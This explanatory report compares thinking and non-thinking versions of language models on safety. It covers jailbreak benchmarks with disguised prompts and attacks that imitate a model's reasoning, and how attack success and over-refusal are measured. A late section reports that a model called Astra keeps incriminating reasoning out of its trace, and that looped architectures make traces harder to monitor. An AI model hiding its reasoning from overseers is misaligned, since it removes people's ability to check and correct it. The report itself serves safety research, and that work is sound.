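# Thinking and non-thinking versions of the same AI model: does extended reasoning add more risk than safety?

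## What are paired thinking and non-thinking models, and why compare them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, whereas an ordinary chat model starts on the answer at once. OpenAI brought reasoning models to the public in September 2024 with o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download, and within about a year most large developers had a reasoning model. Many have released these models in matched versions, one that reasons first and one that answers directly.

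AI safety researchers are particularly interested in these pairs. Extended reasoning makes models better at mathematics, programming and other hard tasks. It may also make them better at recognising and refusing dangerous requests, or better at fulfilling them. Comparing a matched pair gives some evidence of which gain is larger.

A model in *thinking mode* writes out its working, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. In *non-thinking mode*, it answers directly. The trace helps because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A direct answer to a hard question has to come out of very few of these steps. A trace adds many more, and later tokens can use the intermediate results it contains. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, says that a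 single-pass answer "has to get everything right on the first try", whereas a thinking model can try an approach, check it and drop it. The guide's example is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Before the answer begins, the trace divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, and finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly.

Users do not always see the trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a second model, and its newer models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, anyone can read the whole trace. This is one reason open-weight models are useful for this kind of research.

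### How developers train the two versions

In pretraining, the long first stage, a developer trains a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and it usually has three parts.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example responses, which contain long reasoning traces for a thinking model and go straight to the answer for a direct-answer model. Preference optimisation takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the result can provide the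 score, which is why developers of reasoning models have relied so heavily on those subjects.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pair in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct come from the same base model, and both go through all three stages of post-training, with different data at each stage. The Think data include long synthetic traces and difficult problems. The Instruct data include examples of function calling, in which a model asks outside software for information, and the preference stage favours concise replies. The team therefore optimised Instruct for quick conversation, where they considered traces unnecessary, rather than simply removing the trace from Think.

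The direct-answer version was also trained on reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues added thinking traces late in base-model training to prepare the model for later stages, and both Olmo versions start from that base model.

### Two expectations about safety

Thinking might make a model safer by giving it room to notice harm. A model that answers directly commits to helping or refusing in its first few words, while a thinking model can restate the request, consider what the user might do with the answer, and change course before the user sees anything. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), who compared 32 open models at Huawei, similarly propose in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that reflection can move a model from a possibly unsafe state, through a neutral one, to a safe one.

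The opposite expectation is that thinking makes a model better at whatever the user asks for. A model that can catch a mistake in a proof by reasoning through it can also catch one in instructions for something dangerous. The way developers train reasoning lends this worry some support. A member of the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, explains in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that mathematics, code and logic became central because they provide stable rewards for correctness. Rewarding a model for solving an equation gives it no information about which questions to decline. Developers can add other material. The Olmo team's reinforcement learning also covered general chat, where no automatic check can settle what counts as a good reply. How much a thinking model learns about refusing therefore depends on what its developer included in its training.

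This report uses two terms to distinguish these expectations. *Harmful inference* is reasoning that produces something harmful, such as a more usable dangerous answer or a private fact worked out from clues. *Safety judgment* is the ability to tell requests a model should refuse from those it should answer, and to respond accordingly.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) includes tests that are good everyday examples of both. An assistant, such as one in a hospital's patient portal, holds the invented records of three people and has orders to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. One of the three, logged in as themselves, asks for the age difference between them and another patient. To answer, the model has to look up two birth dates and subtract. The result appears nowhere in the records, but it lets the user work out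 roughly when the other patient was born. This is a mild case of harmful inference. Asking whether the other patient has a mental-health diagnosis works the same way and does more damage.

To test safety judgment, Otroshi Shahreza added an exception that allows a patient's data to be shared with an authorised representative named in the patient's record. Suppose a daughter asks for her father's diagnosis. The model should check that his record names her, that she is the person logged in, and that her authorisation covers health data. If so, it should answer. Refusing her would also be a mistake, though a less serious one than telling a stranger.

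Researchers usually measure the two kinds of mistake separately. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Li and colleagues calculate it as the share of unsafe prompts that get an unsafe response, meaning one with harmful content in either the trace or the final answer. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Lower is better for both, but neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless.

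Both expectations can be right at once. In an invented example, a non-thinking model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and one in ten of its answers would work in practice, so it gives two usable answers. Its thinking version complies with only 10, but half of those answers would work, so it gives five. The thinking version has better safety judgment but still provides more harmful help. Finding out whether real models behave this way requires tests that measure more than how often they refuse.

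### Why a matched release resembles a natural experiment

In a controlled experiment, a researcher decides who receives a treatment, often at random, so that the treated and untreated groups should differ in little else. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control produce a similar division. A standard example comes from London in the 1850s, where two companies piped water to houses in the same streets. Only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among the two companies' customers. Neighbours with different suppliers were alike in most other respects, and few had chosen their supplier with cholera in mind.

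A developer that releases matched versions of a model does something similar for reasoning, creating a comparison that most outside researchers could not have arranged themselves. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days. Few university groups can spend that much on just one of the two models. The comparison also benefits from the fact that developers make two versions mainly for speed, cost and quality, which have little to do with how often either version refuses.

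How closely the comparison resembles Snow's depends on the pair of models. Some models have a switch, so a researcher can send the same request to the same weights with thinking on and then off, which is better than a natural experiment. The difference is the *inference-time effect*, the change in behaviour that thinking itself causes with the weights held fixed. If a developer trained the two models separately, the comparison also includes a *training effect*, the change caused by the thinking version's different training. Snow compared neighbours who differed in their water, but separately trained versions differ in both the trace and most of their post-training data, which makes the cause of any gap harder to find.

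### The kinds of pair

| Kind of pair | What the two versions share | Where the non-thinking version comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable model | All the weights | A setting in the request turns thinking off | Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Gemma 4, Apertus 1.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Sibling checkpoints | The base model | The developer post-trains it separately | Olmo 3 Instruct and Think, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Ministral 3 |
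| Distilled reasoning model and its starting model | The starting weights, before further training on a larger model's traces | It existed first, often from another developer | DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models |
| Loosely matched releases | The base model, with separate post-training projects | A separate release by the same developer | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Model with effort levels | All the weights | No true one exists; the lowest effort stands in for it | GPT-OSS (low, medium, high) |

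A *switchable model*, which developers also call a hybrid model, is one set of weights in which the user can turn thinking on or off. The developer has to teach both behaviours to the same network. The Qwen3 team first trained their model on long reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and then added a stage they called thinking mode fusion to restore direct answers. In Apertus 1.5 (an open Swiss model), Qwen3 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, the switch is a flag in the chat template, the code that puts a conversation into the format the model expects.

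The switch does not always work reliably. Otroshi Shahreza found that the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, rarely reasoned when only the flag was on, and had to start its trace by hand. Some Gemma 4 users have had trouble turning thinking off. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer letanloc reported waiting more than 60 seconds for an answer to a simple question and could find no instructions for disabling thinking. A reply explained that a marker at the start of the system prompt turns thinking on and that leaving it out turns thinking off, but another user had read the same advice and still had the problem. A careful comparison has to check that traces appear when thinking is on and not when it is off.

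*Sibling checkpoints* are separate thinking and non-thinking models that a developer trains from the same base model. Olmo 3 is the best documented case. The Qwen and Ministral siblings also have published weights, and their names include "Instruct" for the non-thinking model and "Thinking" or "Reasoning" for the thinking model.

Distillation allows a third kind of comparison. A developer has a large reasoning model write many reasoning traces, then fine-tunes a smaller model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with R1, fine-tuning existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and researchers can compare each distilled model with its original. Li and colleagues do this as part of their study. These pairs isolate the effect of the added training quite well, but a different company usually did the original safety work.

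DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a looser match. DeepSeek built both on the same base model and released them in December 2024 and January 2025, but developed them as separate projects with different aims. Researchers compared them because there was little else of that size to compare in early 2025. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, have three effort levels and no official non-thinking mode. Comparing low and high effort can show the effect of more thinking, but not how thinking compares with no thinking.

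Some model families have no such pair. According to Otroshi Shahreza, Meta's Llama models and the European EuroLLM models have no thinking mode. Other models, which Alibaba Cloud classes as thinking-only, always think before they reply.

### Why Qwen split its models and later rejoined them

When Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, the switch between thinking and non-thinking modes was one of its main attractions. Three months later the team dropped it, announcing that they would train Instruct and Thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible" (quoted in VentureBeat). The new models were labelled 2507, for July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, noted that the thinking version of the 30-billion-parameter model arrived one day after its Instruct partner, and called the split a reversal of the April design.

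*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* gives the fullest account of the reasons. The hard part was the data. Customers value an instruct model for short, direct, correctly formatted replies, often on repetitive work such as labelling or rewriting, where they send huge numbers of requests and want each one to be cheap. A good thinking model uses tokens freely, explores alternatives and keeps a long line of argument in order. Training one network to do both can easily spoil both. The traces become bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and less reliable. The essay acknowledges that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality of the data. Many commercial customers also wanted only the fast mode. The newsletter Interconnects took a similar view in July 2025, arguing that the convenience of serving a single model did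 not justify the technical difficulty of training a hybrid.

None of these reasons involves safety. That helps researchers, because a pair would be much less informative if the developer had split the model over one mode's misbehavior.

Other companies kept the modes together. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model with ordinary and extended thinking, and argued that reasoning belonged inside a general model. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has both modes, and DeepSeek merged its two lines in V3.1. Qwen later returned to combined models. TestingCatalog reported that a January 2026 version of Qwen3-Max combined thinking and non-thinking. Qwen's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists Qwen3.5 as a hybrid with thinking on by default. Qwen3.8 has a non-thinking mode and three levels of effort, according to the model card reproduced in *Qwen3.8 Highlights* by the hosting company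 FriendliAI. The 2507 models and Qwen3-Next therefore belong to a fairly short period, but their weights remain available and researchers still use them.

### Which models still have an off switch

The switch between thinking and non-thinking modes is disappearing from the leading closed models. The table covers models described in their developers' documentation, with an emphasis on those current in 2026.

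| Developer | Users cannot turn thinking off | Partial switch | Users can turn thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 (off only at high effort or below); Claude Sonnet 5.5 (no thinking before the answer, at high effort or below) | Claude Sonnet 5; the Claude 4.5 to 4.8 models |
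| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash (lowest level is "low") | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash (a "minimal" level) | Gemma 4 |
| Alibaba | QwQ and models with "-thinking" in the name | | Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 |

Anthropic's models show the change most clearly. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, thinking is off by default in every Claude model from 4.5 to 4.8. In Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it is on by default but users can turn it off, with a restriction for Opus 5. Trying to turn it off in Opus 5.5 or any Fable or Mythos model returns an error. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest setting removes the thinking before an answer but keeps short progress notes between tool uses.

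According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 had no setting for zero reasoning, and GPT-5.1 made zero reasoning the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* shows that the setting is still available on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, and on GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have it, and OpenAI tells developers to use low reasoning effort instead.

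Google had already made thinking compulsory in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives the same rule for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists no level below "low" for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Neither table includes Gemini 4. Some other Flash models have a "minimal" level, which amounts to no thinking for most queries, but Google warns in *Gemini 3.5 Flash 最新消息*, a Chinese-language page on that model, that the model may still reason a little on complex tasks.

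As a result, researchers outside the companies cannot cleanly compare Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra with reasoning on and off. They can compare levels of reasoning effort, or study smaller, older and open-weight models instead. I expect only some of the findings from those models to carry over, given how much post-training has changed between generations.

Turning thinking "on" or "off" doesn't always determine whether a response contains reasoning. Anthropic notes that Claude models that set their own amount of thinking skip the trace when a request seems simple enough to answer directly, so some responses labeled "thinking" may contain none. These will tend to be responses to easy requests, which could include a harmful request in very plain words. Google Cloud cautions that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its answer with a thinking budget of zero, and a researcher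 who went by the setting alone would count that answer as non-thinking.

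## What can a difference between the two versions show?

Suppose the thinking version of a model complies with 12% of a set of harmful requests and the non-thinking version with 8%. Thinking may have made the model slightly less safe. The same four-point gap could also appear if thinking made the model much safer but the rest of its training made it less safe by a larger amount. The gap could also come from the test itself, for example if the researcher counted dangerous text in a reasoning trace that no user would see.

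### Separating thinking from training

Switching thinking on and off in one set of weights shows the inference-time effect, apart from measurement error, but only for thinking as that model learned to do it. The developer may have trained the two modes differently on safety, even though they share weights. In an example from Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B checks the request against OpenAI's content policy in its trace, finds that the policy disallows it and concludes that it must refuse. A model not trained to consult a policy would produce a different trace, and thinking might affect its behaviour differently.

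Sibling checkpoints differ in their training as well as in whether they produce a reasoning trace. Li and colleagues found a large difference in safety within both the Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 pairs, but a sibling comparison alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from the trace.

Testing both sets of weights in both modes, a two-by-two design, would separate the two effects. The attack success rates below are invented to illustrate this.

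| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct weights | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| Thinking weights | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Effect of training | +12 points | +2 points | |

An ordinary sibling comparison uses only the 8% and the 12%. The full table shows that the thinking version's training made the model far more compliant, and that its trace then undid most of the damage. If Y stands for the attack success rate, I for the Instruct weights and T for the Thinking weights, the gap splits exactly:

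Y(T, on) − Y(I, off) = [Y(T, off) − Y(I, off)] + [Y(T, on) − Y(T, off)]

The first bracket is the training effect with thinking off, here +12 points. The second is the inference-time effect of thinking in the Thinking weights, here −8. Going through the other corner of the table gives the same total of +4, but splits it into +2 for thinking and +2 for training. The splits differ because thinking helps the Thinking weights and slightly harms the other set, which statisticians call an interaction. When the interaction is large, there is no single "effect of thinking" to report, and a researcher should publish all four numbers.

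Sibling models leave two of the four cells empty, because the Instruct model has no thinking mode and the Thinking model has no off mode. A researcher can ask the first to reason before answering and force the second to answer immediately, but then each model works in a format its developer didn't train it for. Developers could fairly easily make a cleaner comparison by post-training one base model twice, with different data but a working thinking switch both times.

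*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* has some of what is needed to separate the effect of training on reasoning traces from the effect of thinking before answering. Its models include Qwen3-8B, which can run with thinking on or off, and a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on R1's reasoning traces. Li and colleagues discuss the distilled models in both modes, but do not use the four combinations of model and mode to separate the two effects.

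### Whether an unsafe trace counts

Li and colleagues tested models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. They classed ten of the models as switchable. Six formed three sibling pairs, and five were DeepSeek distillations. Each model received about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public test sets. AdvBench supplied 520 of them, HarmBench and XSTest 200 each, SorryBench 9,236 and StrongREJECT 11,573. The SorryBench and StrongREJECT prompts include many versions of the same requests, disguised to get past a model's safety training. The team then repeated the tests with four attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. In all, they made 4.6 million calls to the models.

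A second model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged whether each trace and each answer was safe. Its verdicts varied between runs, so the team ran it nine times and took the majority verdict. They counted a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was judged unsafe.

That last rule matters a great deal. The study gives separate rates for traces and answers for four models that can run with thinking on or off, tested on SorryBench without the added reasoning attacks. The last two columns below show each of these rates minus the rate with thinking off.

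| Model | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe trace or answer, thinking on | Unsafe answer, thinking on | Gap if traces count | Gap if only answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 15.63% | 11.48% | +6.84 | +2.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 21.88% | 13.30% | +14.85 | +6.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 15.43% | 9.25% | +8.96 | +2.78 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 12.31% | 9.12% | −2.61 | −5.80 |
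| Average | 9.30% | 16.31% | 10.79% | +7.01 | +1.49 |

Thinking raises the average unsafe rate by 7 points, from 9.30% to 16.31%, if unsafe traces count, but by 1.5 points, to 10.79%, if only answers count. The other 5.5 points are responses in which the model wrote something unsafe in its trace and then gave a safe answer. Li and colleagues report that reasoning multiplies Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate by 3.1. The factor is 1.9 if only answers count.

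The small average for answers also combines changes in opposite directions. Thinking made the three Qwen models worse by 3.9 points on average and GLM-4.5-Air better by 5.8. GLM-4.5-Air improves under both rules, so the choice of rule cannot explain why it differs from the Qwen models.

The same figures show that the trace and the answer are only loosely connected. On average, 10.93% of responses have an unsafe trace, 10.79% have an unsafe answer, and 16.31% have at least one of the two. So about 5.4% have both, and another 5.4% have an unsafe answer after a trace that the judge rated safe. Someone who read only the traces would have missed about half of the unsafe answers, going by this judge's verdicts.

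Which rule is better depends on who can read the trace. With an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B, a dangerous detail in the trace is as useful as one in the answer. With a hosted model whose developer hides the trace, the user sees only the answer. An unsafe trace may still be a warning sign about the model, but it isn't a harmful response in the same sense. Studies should report both figures, as this one does for a few models.

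Some traces may also have been wrongly judged unsafe. A model deciding whether to refuse a request for fake news has to mention fake news, and Li and colleagues found that their judge sometimes flags such traces. For one trace that led to a plain refusal, the judge returned "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts almost eliminates an error that happens 10% of the time, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes more often than not. If the judge wrongly flags a certain kind of trace 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 73% of the time. Since only the thinking mode has traces to misjudge, these errors make thinking look more dangerous than it is.

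The team suggests having an ordinary language model write a short analysis before giving its verdict, and telling it that merely analysing a dangerous question is safe. They say this made the classifications more accurate and consistent, but also made judging slower and more expensive.

### Other ways to get a misleading gap

The main problem with comparing siblings is that their safety training data may differ. If the developer included fewer examples of refusal in the thinking version's training, thinking will look riskier than it is. If the thinking version received more or better safety data, thinking will look safer than it is. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, although Olmo 3 is an exception because its training data is public. Comparisons of loosely matched releases, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, are especially vulnerable to this problem.

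In switchable models, a more likely problem is that the developer hardly trained the non-thinking mode, which tends to exaggerate the effects of thinking. If the model learned to refuse mainly by reasoning about requests, turning thinking off removes a step it relies on, so thinking looks safer than it would in a comparison with a properly trained direct-answer model. If the non-thinking mode performs poorly in general, its harmful answers will also be poor, so thinking will seem to add more harmful ability than it does.

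GPT-OSS is an extreme case because it has no official non-thinking mode. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-OSS-20B go straight to its answer, but in one of their examples it wrote out its thoughts anyway before refusing. On AdvBench under their strongest attack, GPT-OSS-120B complied with none of the requests at high effort and with 35.2% of them in the improvised non-thinking mode. Some of that gap probably comes from the protection that thinking gives and some from the unusual format, but the study's results don't show how much each contributes.

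Switching modes may also change the model's instructions. The study's prompts for ByteDance's Seed-OSS describe the model as having "reflective ability" in thinking mode and as able to answer in one step in non-thinking mode. A difference between the two modes, in either direction, could come partly from this wording.

Sampling settings are usually a smaller concern. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. The *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens, and *top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Li and colleagues used the developers' suggested values, which for Qwen3-Next were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the Thinking model, and 0.7 and 0.8 for the Instruct model. The Thinking model's lower temperature makes it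 less random, but its higher top-p makes it more random, so the net bias is hard to predict. An advantage of using the suggested values is that they test the models as most people run them.

Randomness matters more if a test allows several attempts at a request and counts it as a success if any attempt succeeds. A request that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. At 10%, the figure is 65%. A more random mode will usually look less safe on such a test, even if its typical answer is no worse. Researchers cannot always remove the randomness. The security company Penligent's *Qwen3.8 Jailbreak Risk* (2026) notes that Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max-Preview raises any temperature below 0.6 to 0.6. Researchers testing that model can only repeat each request many times and report the share of attempts that succeeded.

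Token limits affect thinking models almost exclusively. Li and colleagues cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, reasoning that most responses to safety tests are short, but their prompt for Seed-OSS in thinking mode sets a budget of 16,384 tokens for the trace. A model that used the whole budget would have been cut off halfway through its thinking and never answered. An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so the cut-off makes thinking look safer if only answers count. The bias is weaker if traces count, because they include any dangerous text the model wrote before the cut-off. Reporting how many traces reached the limit would show whether this matters in practice.

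A test can also be too easy to show a difference. Without the reasoning attacks, or with the weaker kind, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly safe on AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench even in the improvised mode. The large gap between its modes appeared only under stronger attack. GPT-5.2, one of the commercial models in the study, had an attack success rate of 0.19% on AdvBench, which is one prompt out of 520. When both versions have attack success rates near zero, the measured gap is also near zero, whatever the real difference. Even if a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Ratios are especially unreliable here, because going from one failure to three would triple the rate.

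Larger test sets help less than their size suggests. If SorryBench's 9,236 prompts were independent, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. But the set combines 44 kinds of harmful behaviour with 20 ways of disguising a request, and a model that handles one version of a request badly will often handle others badly too. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and an average gap of 1.5 points across four models with conflicting results is weak evidence of a general difference.

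When a company hosts a model, it may run separate software that blocks requests or answers, so researchers test the model and its filter together. Li and colleagues encountered this with Grok 4.1 Fast, whose auxiliary safety mechanism returned errors instead of answers. If one filter covers both modes, it will usually make them look safer and more alike than the underlying model is. If it covers only one, the filter's effect will be attributed to that mode. Penligent adds that the same Qwen model may have different filters and system instructions in a chat product and in a developer interface, and that the model behind a preview name can change without notice. Thinking and non-thinking tests run a week apart might therefore be tests of different models. Researchers can avoid these problems by running open weights locally.

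A hosted model may respond differently to the researcher as the test goes on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests could plausibly be flagged. If they tested high effort before low effort, low effort would look safer than it should. Alternating between the settings, or using separate accounts, would reduce the problem.

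### Computation that continues without a trace

All of these comparisons assume that a model does little reasoning with thinking off. It always does some, because each token passes through the network's layers in turn and every layer is a step of computation. A model can therefore work out simple things without writing anything down. How much it can work out before producing a token depends on the number of successive steps, which researchers call its *depth*.

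Some newer models have more depth than you would expect from their number of layers. On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, who called the technique "recurrent depth".

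A model with recurrent depth is also called a looped transformer. It sends a token through the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back into it without writing any text in between (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). The model continues towards its next word only after the last pass. The extra passes can do some of the work that would otherwise appear in a trace.

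OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much difference this makes in Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Pachocki's depth figure suggests that Astra still has to write out most of its reasoning on hard problems.

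A factor of two could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post that quotes Pachocki's statement, cites an estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing any reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long. The post cautions that the estimate is rough and that repeated passes through the same layers would probably add less than new layers. It also argues that total depth matters much more than looping itself, so a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one.

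Hidden steps make the gap in paired comparisons smaller. Turning thinking off removes the trace but leaves these steps in place, so the researcher is comparing a lot of reasoning with a little, though they might think they are comparing it with none. The difference still correctly measures what the trace adds, but it underestimates the effect of reasoning as a whole on both harmful ability and safety judgment. Astra's thinking can't be turned off, so for Astra this applies to comparisons between effort levels, but the technique is spreading to other models. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) notes two looped models announced within a few days of each other in November, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token and, the company says, reaches the right answer with fewer tokens.

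A visible trace may also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The company does not link this to recurrent depth, and Pachocki has said that traces are getting harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture. A model that keeps harmful reasoning out of its trace will score better under a rule that counts traces, even if its answers are just as harmful.

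### How a model can refuse more and still become riskier

Even if a study deals with all of these problems and finds that thinking lowers the attack success rate, the model could still do more harm if its harmful answers have become more usable, as in the example in the previous section. Penligent similarly notes, about screenshots of alleged attacks on Qwen3.8, that text can sound dangerous but be wrong or incomplete.

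A simple way to take the quality of the answers into account is to multiply two quantities. Let P be the *compliance rate*, which is the attack success rate written as a fraction. Let S be the *severity*, the average harmfulness of an answer when the model does comply, on a scale from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a fully usable one. The risk per harmful request is then P × S. With the subscript 0 for non-thinking and 1 for thinking, the change in risk splits exactly into two parts:

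P₁S₁ − P₀S₀ = (P₁ − P₀)S₀ + P₁(S₁ − S₀)

The first part is the effect of complying more or less often if the answers stay as harmful as before. The second is the effect of the answers becoming more or less harmful, at the new compliance rate.

In an invented example, a non-thinking model receives 1,000 harmful requests and complies with 120, at an average severity of 0.2, for a total of 24 units of harm. The thinking version complies with 80, but its answers are better and their average severity is 0.5, for a total of 40. Refusing more often removed 8 units (−0.04 × 0.2 × 1,000 = −8), and better answers added 24 (0.08 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 24). Total harm therefore rose by 16 units, or two thirds, although the attack success rate fell by a third.

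Thinking reduces risk only if compliance falls by a larger factor than severity rises. The thinking model in the example complies two thirds as often as the non-thinking one, so it would be riskier if its answers were more than one and a half times as severe, which means a severity above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the two would be equally risky.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the baseline. Valuing the avoided answers at the new severity gives −20 units for refusing more and +36 for better answers, with the same total of 16. Both splits are valid, but researchers who report how much each part contributed have to state which one they used.

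Average severity is also hard to compare between versions, because each average covers only the requests that version answered. If the thinking version refuses minor requests that the other version answers, but still answers serious ones, its average severity is higher even if it is no more capable. If it instead refuses the worst requests, its average can be lower even if it answers every remaining request more capably. Comparing the versions only on requests that both answered gives a better measure of ability, though those requests may not be typical of the rest.

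### Better judgment or just more refusals

If the thinking model complies with fewer harmful requests, it may have better safety judgment, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. The attack success rate alone cannot show which is true.

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how well people detect faint signals. Someone who says "yes, I heard it" every time never misses a tone, but also reports tones that weren't there. Their solution was a measure of *discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Applied to refusals, it is:

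d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The further apart a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests are on this scale, the higher its d′. A model that refuses both equally often has a d′ of zero, however cautious it is.

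Three invented models show why this is useful.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Thinking, version A | 97% | 25% | 2.56 |
| Thinking, version B | 97% | 10% | 3.16 |

Both thinking versions cut the attack success rate from 10% to 3%. Version B has better safety judgment, but Version A only refuses more readily, and it now refuses a quarter of harmless requests. Version A's d′ hasn't changed, and a developer could probably have got much the same result by making the non-thinking model more cautious.

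d′ assumes that a model scores each request for harmfulness and refuses those above a cut-off, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Real models may not fit these assumptions, in which case changing only the cut-off can change d′ somewhat. So when two models have very different refusal rates, a small difference in d′ is weak evidence that one is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

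Saturated tests are also a problem for d′. A refusal rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers commonly add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. With this correction, refusing every prompt gives a z of about 3.10 on a 520-prompt test but only 2.81 on a 200-prompt test, so the same behaviour gives a higher d′ on the longer test.

The choice of harmless requests matters at least as much. If they are all about recipes and holiday plans, almost any model will answer them and d′ will be high. Requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, test judgment much better. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts of this kind alongside 200 harmful ones. Li and colleagues used the set but reported only attack success rates, so their results can't show whether a model that complied less often had better judgment or was just more inclined to refuse.

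## What happens when thinking is switched on in the same model?

Switching thinking on makes some models comply with more harmful requests and others with fewer. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3, which has public weights and comes in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Three groups of researchers found that thinking made Qwen3 less safe, while a fourth found that it made the middle sizes safer.

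### Qwen3 under attack

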